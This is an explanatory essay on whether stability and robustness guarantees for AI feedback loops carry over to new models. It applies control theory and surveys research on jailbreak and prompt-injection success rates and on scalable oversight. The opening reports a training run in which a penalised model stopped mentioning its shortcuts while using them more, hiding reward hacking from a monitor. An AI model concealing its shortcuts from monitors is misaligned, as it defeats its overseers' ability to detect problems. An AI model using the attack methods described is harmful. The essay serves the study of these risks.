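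Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. That comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts.

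A monitor that counted references to shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the problem grew. If shortcuts actually rose by 26%, each one produced only about 31% as many references as before. If a thermostat's sensor registered only 31% of the error, its gain would fall from 0.5 to about 0.155. The gain could then grow almost 13-fold, rather than fourfold, before the loop became unstable. The gain margin improves as the sensor fails because the controller responds less to each error and is therefore less likely to overcorrect.

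This result violates the assumption that a reading keeps the same relation to the plant's state when the controller acts on it. Google's figures compare only the start and end of training, so they don't show whether the silence about shortcuts spread gradually or suddenly. A more capable model might hide its shortcuts better, but this run tested only the effect of a penalty.

A gradual loss of accuracy can have an abrupt effect on the whole loop. In the earlier example, each generation of models amplified the drift it inherited by a factor of 1.6, retraining removed half, and one new unit appeared. Now suppose the sensors detect only a share q of the drift, and retraining removes half of what they detect. Then r is 1.6·(1 − 0.5·q).

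| Share of drift detected (q) | r | Where true drift settles | What the sensors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 25 | 20 |
| 75% | 1.00 | It grows forever | It grows forever |

If the sensors go from detecting all of the drift to missing a tenth of it, the drift grows by about 3 units. If they miss a fifth, it grows by almost 17 more, and if they miss a quarter, it never settles. A developer can't work out from the readings alone how much the sensors miss, because a reading of 5 could mean that they detect all of a drift of 5 or half of a drift of 10.

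## When does a stability margin carry over from one system to another?

Control engineers have always had to deal with plants that change, because machines wear out and aircraft get lighter as they burn fuel. They have several ways to keep a guarantee valid through a change, and each requires knowing something about the change in advance.

### A guarantee for a set of plants

The thermostat's gain margin is a guarantee of this kind. If a heat pump is *k* times as strong as the original, the loop with fresh readings is stable when *ak* is between 0 and 2. A gain of *a* = 0.5 therefore works for every *k* between 0 and 4, including heat pumps that nobody has built yet. But the owner can rely on this guarantee for a new heat pump only if they know that its *k* is in that range.

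A lower gain covers a wider set but corrects errors more slowly. At a gain of 0.1, k can go up to 20, but with the original heat pump (k = 1) the thermostat needs 22 checks instead of four to remove 90% of an error.

For some AI loops, a developer might be able to bound k without measuring every new model. In Itkin's numerical experiment, k corresponds to w, the fraction of the distance to a suggested correction that an agent moves. If agents never move past the suggestion, w is at most 1. A harness with a gain of 0.28, just below the ceiling for corrections five rounds old, would then be stable with any agent that moves at least part of the way, however capable it is. This guarantee does not hold for an agent that moves past the suggestion or away from it. It also covers only changes in how strongly the agent responds, so it would not cover a model that has gained a controller of its own,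 as Llama-3.3-70B seemed to have when it resisted steering.

### The distance between two plants

A new plant can differ from the old one in other ways, such as responding later. *Frequency domain uncertainty and the graph topology* (Vinnicombe, 1993) defined a distance between linear plants that covers all such differences. It refines an older measure called the gap metric.

To find the distance, an engineer feeds both plants the same steady oscillation and compares the size and timing of their responses, P₁ and P₂. The distance is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

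|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)).

The denominator gives little weight to a difference between plants that both respond very strongly, because feedback largely evens out such differences. The distance ranges from 0, for identical plants, to 1.

The formula alone would be useless for judging stability because it puts unstable plants arbitrarily close to every stable one, as Young (1998) points out in *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation*. Vinnicombe therefore added a test, based on how many times a certain curve circles a point, that sets the distance to 1 for these misleading pairs.

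The loop's margin, b, is also a number between 0 and 1, and is larger when disturbances anywhere in the loop have less effect. The theorem is that a linear controller that stabilises one plant with margin b also stabilises every linear plant whose distance from that plant is less than b.

For the thermostat with a gain of 0.5 and fresh readings, b is 0.447. A heat pump k times as strong as the original is at a distance of (k − 1)/(k + 1) from it, for k between 1 and 4. Doubling the strength therefore gives a distance of 0.33, which is within the margin. The theorem guarantees stability up to a k of about 2.6, although the true limit is 4. Making the plant respond one check later puts it at a distance of 0.8, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although the delayed loop is stable at this gain.

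The theorem is cautious because it uses only the margin and the distance. Young explains that the margin alone can't guarantee stability for a larger set of plants, because some other controller with the same margin would fail to stabilize one of the extra plants. An engineer who knows that only the strength has changed can use the exact limit.

Each change also uses up some of the margin. After one doubling, the theorem guarantees a margin of at least 0.12, down from 0.447 (the actual margin is 0.32). A second doubling is another step of about a third, but it raises k to 4, where the loop stops being stable. A developer who compared each upgrade only with the original margin would approve both, because each step is smaller than 0.447.

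The distance can be useful because an engineer can measure it before connecting the new plant to the controller. Measuring it has been hard without knowing both plants' equations. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, know of no earlier method that works directly from experiments. Their method repeatedly feeds the same signal to both systems and concentrates it on the frequencies where the systems differ most. Its estimates closely matched those of standard software in simulations of gas turbines, but it applies only to linear systems with one input and one output.

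### Distances between language models

Researchers have also defined distances between language models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents 1,018 models by the probabilities each assigns to a fixed set of texts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the method to prompted responses. *LLM DNA* (2025) compares the meanings of models' outputs on a random sample of prompts.

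These distances compare outputs, but two models with similar outputs can behave very differently in a loop. Suppose two models repair programs identically in 999 cases out of 1,000. In the remaining case, the first model leaves the program unchanged, while the second makes a change that it reverses in the next round. If the loop reaches that program, the first model settles and the second cycles forever.

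Conversely, two models might word every answer differently but have the same correction and corruption rates. They would be far apart on any map of their outputs, but accuracy would change in the same way in both loops.

An AI counterpart to Vinnicombe's theorem would need a distance between systems that reflects how they behave in a feedback loop, and a stability margin measured on the same scale. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that its distance between models is a metric in the mathematical sense, but Young's example shows that a metric can still be useless for judging stability.

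Even in ordinary engineering, the margin is hard to calculate when the controller is a neural network. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, trained a network to control simulated plants and calculated the distances between the plants. Wafi cautions that these figures measure only how far apart the plants are. A guarantee that stability carries over also requires the controller's margin, and the formula for that margin applies only to linear controllers. An engineer could approximate the network with a linear controller near an equilibrium, but the guarantee would then hold only near that equilibrium.

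### Stable systems that become unstable together

Even a separate stability proof for every model doesn't make it safe to switch between them. Suppose a system has two kinds of error, x and y, and either of two models can process them at each step:

- Model A turns (x, y) into (2y, 0).
- Model B turns (x, y) into (0, 2x).

As matrices, these are [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. Model A removes all the x errors but turns each y error into two x errors, and model B does the opposite. If either model runs twice in a row, no errors are left. Measured alone, each would look like an ideal corrector. But if they take turns, starting with model B and one x error, the errors go

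(1, 0) → (0, 2) → (4, 0) → (0, 8) → (16, 0),

and the x errors quadruple every two steps. A developer who sends requests alternately to two models, perhaps to save money, could create a loop like this.

One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period between switches. If each model here always runs for at least two steps, the first run eliminates the errors. Engineers can calculate a sufficient dwell time for systems with known equations, and *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives a method.

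A slow language model can accidentally provide a dwell time, which is a minimum wait between switches. Du and Chan use a language model to choose a controller's settings, and they describe the resulting loop as a switched system. The settings can't change more often than the model can respond. A faster successor could change them more often, which could destabilise the loop even if its choices were equally good, unless the harness enforced a minimum wait.

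The other remedy is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single quantity that decreases whichever system is running. If one exists, any order of switching is safe. If each model above multiplied errors by 0.9 instead of 2, the larger of x and y would be such a function, because it would shrink by at least 10% at every step. With a factor of 2, no common Lyapunov function can exist, because some orders of switching make the errors grow.

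Both remedies require an analysis of every system in the group. They also usually assume that all the systems share an equilibrium. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) makes this assumption in its problem setup. If two thermostats with gains of 0.5 and targets of 20 and 24 degrees take turns, the room temperature ends up swinging between about 21.3 and 22.7 degrees forever. Two models with slightly different standards for a good answer could keep rewriting each other's work in the same way.

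### Matching the controller to the plant

A single controller rarely suits an aircraft both at take-off and at high altitude. Engineers can design a controller for each of several flight conditions and have the autopilot switch between or blend them according to a measurement such as airspeed. This is called gain scheduling, and the measurement is called the scheduling variable. For example, if the outdoor temperature determines the heat pump's strength, k, a thermostat can look up k for the current temperature and set its gain to 0.5/k, so that it always removes half of the error.

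In the early 1990s, Jeff Shamma and Michael Athans analysed when gain scheduling is safe. Stability at every fixed condition is not enough, for the same reason it was not enough with models A and B. The scheduling variable also has to change slowly compared with the loop and capture whatever changes the plant's behaviour. If the heat pump's strength also depends on humidity, a schedule based on temperature alone could set the wrong gain.

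The evidence suggests that a capability score does not determine how a model behaves in the loop, so a developer could not rely on it as the scheduling variable, for example by applying weaker corrections or more checks to models that score higher. In Zhang and colleagues' programming experiment, two models with almost equal scores under a minimal harness gained very different amounts from the same checks and recovery features. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models that passed through the same safety score later changed at different speeds.

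The requirement for slow change is easier to meet. A new release changes the system abruptly, but the loop can usually settle before the next release.

A more serious obstacle is that a schedule is reliable only under the conditions its designers tested. Test pilots extend an aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes in small steps, and airlines then stay inside that range. A new frontier model is more capable than any model used to build the schedule, so its developer has to extrapolate. A schedule based on capability is therefore more plausible for a company that runs many small models than for one releasing the most capable model yet.

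A property of the loop itself would make a better scheduling variable. In Itkin's setting, a developer could measure w, how far a new model moves towards a suggestion, and set the harness's gain to 0.14/w, about half the ceiling for a lag of five rounds. The developer would have to measure w again for every new model, and w could change while the system runs.

### Controllers that adjust themselves

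An adaptive controller makes such measurements continuously and adjusts its own parameters. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots for aircraft that flew in widely varying conditions. One early method, the MIT rule, changed each parameter in whatever direction reduced the error. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), engineers soon found that the rule could become unstable, especially if there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. The engineers turned to Lyapunov functions, and by about 1980 they had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable.

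Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how fragile these proofs were. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between an input and its effect. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that the designer believed had one stage of lag but that had two more, which were about 15 times as fast. Engineers routinely leave such fast stages out of their models.

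| Signal the plant had to follow | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation, 2.6 cycles per second | None | Unstable |
| Oscillation, 1.3 cycles per second | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Oscillation, 2.6 cycles per second | Unstable |
| Constant | Oscillation, 1.3 cycles per second | Seemed to settle, then unstable |
| Zero | Constant | Settled for a long time, then unstable |

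At 2.6 cycles per second, the extra lag delayed the plant's response by half a cycle, so corrections pushed the wrong way. In the test with no disturbance, the loop became unstable while the controller's parameters were still well inside the range calculated to be safe using linear analysis, so an engineer watching that range would have had no warning.

In the last two tests, the parameters drifted. A thermostat's gain can drift too. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and rises at every check by 0.01 times the squared error. With the windows closed and the room 4 degrees too cold, the error soon disappears and the gain stops at about 0.7. If an open window cools the room by half a degree between checks, the error never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising. With a check every ten minutes, it passes the ceiling of 2 in about a week. If the readings are also one check old, unknown to the designer, the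 ceiling is 1 and the gain passes it in less than a day.

If the window lets in half as much cold, the system still becomes unstable, but it takes four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues found the same relation in their constant-disturbance test, where the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance. With a smaller disturbance, a system therefore appears to behave well for longer before it fails.

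A developer could build a similar loop by increasing the training pressure on a model as long as it fails any safety tests. If 2% of the tests have the wrong answer marked as correct, a well-behaved model will always fail some of them, and the pressure will keep rising. The loop might look stable for many rounds before the pressure damages something the tests don't measure.

In a 1983 version of the same paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version allows their use where engineers can fall back on a controller known to be stable or have other "safety nets".

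According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers responded with two kinds of fix. The first is to keep the signals entering the loop varied enough to reveal the correct parameter values, so that the parameters can't drift unnoticed. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström suggests monitoring the signals and, when they are not informative, either adding small test inputs or switching off adaptation. Rohrs and colleagues caution that even with varied signals, the system may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

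The other repair is to change the rule that adjusts the parameters. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) keep the parameters within fixed limits and prove that the errors then stay bounded for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's, whatever signal the plant has to follow. To set those limits, the engineer still has to know how large the unmodelled effects can be. For the thermostat, limiting the gain to 0.9 would prevent the failure with fresh readings and with readings one check old, but that limit would be too high with readings two checks old, where the ceiling is 0.618.

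Using a larger neural network to model the plant may not remove this requirement. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller can tolerate unmodelled effects below some threshold. It notes that a deeper or wider network may leave less of the plant unmodelled but may also lower this threshold. It leaves the size of the trade-off to future research.

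Anderson (2005) explains in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that a plant model fitted while one controller is running may be accurate only for a limited range of controllers. Switching to a new controller chosen using that model can therefore cause instability. An AI system's correction and corruption rates have the same weakness, because a harness designed using those rates may change them.

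### When an equilibrium disappears

Sometimes a small, smooth change in a plant removes its equilibrium altogether. This is one kind of bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria as some parameter varies. Suppose drift across model generations follows

d(k+1) = 0.5·d(k) + 0.1·d(k)² + u.

Each generation inherits half of its predecessor's drift, and u is the new drift. The squared term adds disproportionately more drift when drift is already large, as might happen if a badly drifted model also checked its successor poorly.

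| New drift per generation (u) | Where drift settles | Small deviations multiplied each generation by | Generations needed to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.624 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 34 |
| Above 0.625 | Nowhere | – | – |

Going from 0.6 to 0.63 adds only 5% to the new drift, but it turns a loop that settles at 2 into one whose drift grows without limit. The level of drift gives little warning of this change. The recovery rate gives more, because the system takes longer to return to equilibrium after a small disturbance as it nears the threshold, an effect called critical slowing down. It happens here because the pull back towards equilibrium falls to zero at the point where the equilibrium vanishes.

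Slowing recovery gives a warning only if u rises gradually. If one new training method raised u from 0.4 to 0.7 in a single generation, the recovery rate would look healthy until the change. A large shock can also cause a failure without any slowing beforehand. At u = 0.4, the drift settles at 1, but it keeps growing if a shock pushes it above 4. The recovery rate measures the response to small deviations, so it doesn't show how far the drift is from that limit.

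Recovery can speed up as a system approaches instability. As the undelayed thermostat's gain rises from 0.5 to 1, errors die out faster, although the gain is getting closer to its ceiling of 2. At a gain of 1.5, errors shrink at the same rate as at 0.5, so an engineer has to track their direction as well as their size to tell the two gains apart.

Measurements of the old loop also cannot predict a change that replaces its equation, such as the reasoning training that removed the effect of past mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

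Slowing can also be a false alarm, because a loop may become sluggish and stay that way without losing its equilibrium. Neural networks that train at the edge of stability reach the threshold at which linear theory predicts instability, yet they keep improving.

For loops that run many times with the same model, such as self-correction or a group of agents, a developer can introduce small errors and measure the recovery. This is much harder across model generations. At u = 0.6, a deviation takes between six and seven generations to halve, so several new models would have changed the system before a developer could see the slow recovery.

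## Do robustness and oversight measurements follow trends across capability levels?

The theorems on transfer between plants apply only if a developer can limit in advance how a successor will differ. A developer who can't do that can instead measure several existing models, plot the results against size or ability, and extend the line. This works well for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls steadily as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Safety measurements have followed less regular trends.

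### Attack success and model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. The researchers used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the Pythia models on six classification tasks, such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer. The attacks added a few tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of an input. The strongest attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find tokens that will change its answer. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the tokens are added.

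On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, model size made no difference. A developer who tested only film reviews would have found a convincing trend that did not hold on the other two tasks.

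The larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because those versions had already received safety training, unlike the classifiers.

### Attack compute and defence compute

The trends were much cleaner when the researchers kept the model fixed and varied the attacker's effort. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute the attacker spends, their fitted curves have the form

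ρ/(1 − ρ) = A·κ^a,

where A and *a* are constants for a given model, task and attack. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. An attacker who spends 100 times as much multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the success rate to about 17%.

The defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model, train it on the attacked examples, and repeat. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute than smaller ones to reach the same robustness.

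Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against defence compute, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must do the same to keep that success rate. The slope was below 1 for every model they studied, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.7, for example, if the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute, the attacker needs only 128 times as much.

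Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This conjecture is based on fairly small classifiers. It also depends on models continuing to grow, because with a slope below 1, extra training alone lets the attacker catch up.

The result also depends on the type of attack. Training against tokens at the end of the input protected larger models fairly well when the attacker placed the tokens 90% of the way through, but it did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning.

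### Newer models and other attacks

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs to make a model comply with half of a set of harmful requests. It compared GCG with a low-compute attack that puts the request into a ready-made template, such as a role-play. The table shows the results for three Qwen2.5 models, with compute in trillions of operations.

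| Parameters | GCG: compute for 50% success | GCG: success within ten steps | Template: compute for 50% success | Template: success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

Breaching the largest model with GCG took 20 times as much compute as breaching the smallest. Much of that increase comes from model size, because every step of the attack runs the target model and the largest has 14 times as many parameters. The template attack, which needs less compute, still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest model. An attacker can use that method instead, so a developer who plotted only the GCG results would overestimate the largest model's robustness.

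Training mattered at least as much as size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training. The template attack succeeded within ten steps on every request to the base model and on 50% of requests after training on example answers. Its success rate then rose to 67% after the next stage and 90% after the last. In another model, safety training cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal, but raised it from 36% to 67% for GCG.

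Some of the best evidence on frontier models comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, mostly from 2025, by hiding instructions in material such as emails and code. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models, as measured by a graduate-level science test, were slightly harder to hijack, with a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, so this figure alone doesn't establish a trend.

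Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more to its robustness than its capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% to 1.0% to 0.5% as capability rose. A developer might therefore find a trend within one family, but that trend could end when the training recipe changes.

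Other studies disagree even on the direction of the trend. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no systematic relationship between size and robustness in ten large models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent relationship between capability and robustness. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) reports that models producing better work were easier to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest of three models was the least robust, but the researchers had also changed the attacking model.

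### Lines that bend

Some measures do follow a clear line over a wide range. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted the formula

attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀(number of parameters).

The attacks here include random noise and masks, which are milder than GCG. The formula gives an attack success rate of about 21% for a model with one billion parameters and zero for one with 35 billion. For larger models it gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so the fitted line cannot hold at every model size.

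A trend can also change at the low end of capability. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 language models that learned a task from examples in an attacked prompt. Models with less than 70% accuracy without an attack had almost no robustness, whatever their size. Above that level, robustness generally rose with capacity. Tests of only the weaker models would have missed this rise.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, combine both bends in a model of oversight, where one AI system supervises another that is usually more capable. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that one player beats another is

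1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

Each AI system has a rating for general ability and another for skill at a particular task. Task skill stays flat while the system is too weak to do the task, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further gains in ability no longer help. A line fitted in one of these three capability regimes doesn't apply in the others.

They tested this shape with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then stop somewhere from 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so a player who knows this sequence can't improve any further. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game and ran the programs against one another. Skill followed the predicted shape, with some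 deviations among the weaker models. They measured general ability with a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, which may explain some of those deviations.

To see how inaccurate a fitted line can be, suppose skill rises one point for each point of ability between 1000 and 1300 and is constant outside that range. The table shows the chance of beating an opponent with a skill of 1300.

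| General ability | True skill | Skill according to the line | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1000 | 800 | 15% | 5% |
| 1100 | 1100 | 1100 | 24% | 24% |
| 1200 | 1200 | 1200 | 36% | 36% |
| 1300 | 1300 | 1300 | 50% | 50% |
| 1600 | 1300 | 1600 | 50% | 85% |

The line fits perfectly between 1000 and 1300. At 1600 it overstates skill by 300 points and predicts an 85% win rate, but the true rate is 50%. More measurements inside that range would not reveal the error.

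Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed in four simulated tasks if the supervised system were 400 points more capable than the first overseer. They allowed a chain of overseers, in which each trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one. The estimates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, and in the task with the highest figure, an overseer that guessed at random would succeed half the time. All the estimates assume that skill never levels off. Oversight would succeed less often than estimated if the overseer's skill levelled off first, and more often if the supervised system's did.

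### Does the metric create the jump?

Models can seem to gain an ability suddenly when scores stay flat as models get larger, then rise steeply. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

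Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but its test score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A pass mark can make the rise even more sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size, while the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses a threshold.

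Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the possible jumps in performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared when answers were scored as multiple choice or had to match exactly. When they used scores that gave partial credit, such as the number of edits needed to correct an answer, the trends became smoother and easier to predict.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept that the choice of score explains many of the jumps. But they point out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A program with one wrong line may be useless, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do little harm. They also warn that researchers chose the smooth scores in hindsight, after seeing the jumps.

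In the table, anyone who knows that the answer has ten tokens can calculate the second column from the first. Nobody has a formula like this for a task such as breaking into a network. Before the jump happens, a forecaster would have to choose the right smooth score and work out how it relates to success.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous.

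Chance can also decide whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed used in training. On a test of addition, their scores fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous metric. If half of such models scored 10% and half scored 90%, the average would be 50%. A company that trained a single successor would get a model that scored either 10% or 90%, so even a perfect forecast of the average would miss that model's score by 40 points.

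### How often trends for single tasks hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see how often task performance follows a simple function of pretraining loss. They found a smooth, predictable trend in only 18 tasks (39%). In the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a line, or showed no trend.

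Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Shah and colleagues cite the same 2024 study as evidence of smooth progress, because it predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. The two findings are compatible, since irregularities in different tasks can cancel out in an average. A developer who needs to forecast one particular safety measure can't rely on this cancellation.

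Small changes in an experiment can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On a test of common sense, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as pretraining loss changed in one study, but followed a clean line in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a test of yes/no questions, one study seemed to show no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of ability. Lourie and colleagues note that better methods may eventually make it possible to forecast task performance reliably.

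More recently, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the record of task-level forecasts as mixed and reports that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. It also cites a more encouraging 2025 finding that pretraining loss corresponds closely to capability across different sizes and architectures when the pretraining data stay the same. But developers often change the data between generations, so this finding may not help them forecast a successor.

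These figures all concern capabilities. A loop metric, such as a correction rate or a stability margin, also depends on the prompt and the harness, so there is little reason to expect it to follow a more regular trend than capabilities do.

### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's strategy assumes that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though not that every task follows a trend. Shah and colleagues call this assumption approximate continuity. If it holds, developers can test their safeguards on current models and prepare for the next few steps, without planning for arbitrarily capable systems.

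The assumption doesn't limit how fast capabilities rise over time. If AI systems took over much of the research, research effort could grow so quickly that capabilities rose sharply within months while still following the same trend relative to effort.

Shah and colleagues accept some sudden improvements, provided that a model does not go from incapable to reliable at a task in one step, surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and each surprise affects only a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90% on a task, and the two they describe each came with a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. They also warn that outsiders could discover a better way to use a model already on the market, which would suddenly give its users abilities that nobody had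 tested for safety.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over a well-defended simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result seems to breach the first condition, but it doesn't refute approximate continuity, which concerns general capabilities relative to inputs. GPT-6 Astra may have taken far more compute or research effort to build, and an all-or-nothing score can hide steady progress on the separate steps of an attack. Still, anyone judging the risk by the earlier model's success rate would have had no warning.

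Even if capabilities rise smoothly, a feedback loop can change abruptly. In the earlier model of drift across generations, a 5% increase in the new drift each generation added removed the equilibrium. If change is approximately continuous, a developer could foresee such an increase more easily, but would also need to know the threshold at which the equilibrium disappears.

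## How could one test whether a stability or robustness metric stays valid?

A developer who wants to rely on a loop metric for the next model can treat the metric as a forecast and try to prove it wrong. The steps below do this for a single correction loop.

Suppose a company uses a language model to estimate the cost of building projects from plans and quotes. In every round, a checking program suggests a correction and the model writes a new estimate. The checker takes a round to respond, so its suggestion reflects the error one round ago. For tests, the company uses finished projects with known costs. If e is the estimate's percentage error, the loop should follow

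e(t+1) = e(t) − a·w·e(t−1),

where *a* is the gain set by the harness and w is the share of each suggested correction that the model adopts. This is the delayed thermostat again, so the loop is stable if *a*·w is between 0 and 1. The company has used four models so far and will soon receive a fifth and a sixth.

### Fixing the loop

Before testing, the company has to hold everything except the model constant, including the prompt, tools, gain, delay and mix of projects. Reitich's holdout tests showed how much correction rates can shift when the prompt or the tasks change. The amount of reasoning can also affect results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on groups of four similar questions that most people find easy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 35% of the groups consistently at its low reasoning setting and 68% at its highest.

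A model's name may not identify the model that answers. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their main evaluation, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash had started going to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left out the older model. The company should therefore record the exact version that produced each answer.

The company also has to choose a state variable and a success rule. As in the delayed thermostat, the state is the last two errors. A run might count as a success if the estimate stays within 1% of the true cost for the last ten of 40 rounds. The rule should cover rounds in which the model gives no estimate, because abstentions in Itkin's debates left even the direction of the effect unknown. Itkin's code used more recent readings than intended, so the company should check the delay in its logs.

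*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons to read the logs. An agent can receive conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider. Grading can also go wrong, as in one case the paper cites, where a scoring bug understated a model's performance by 16%. If the company's software read "1.2 million" as 1.2, a steady model would appear to make enormous errors.

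### Disturbing the loop and predicting its recovery

It is hard to tell how a loop corrects errors while the loop is at rest. If the estimate is already right, the checker suggests no change, and a model with a w of 0.2 behaves the same as one with a w of 0.8. The company therefore waits until the estimate has settled, adds 10% to it and records what happens next.

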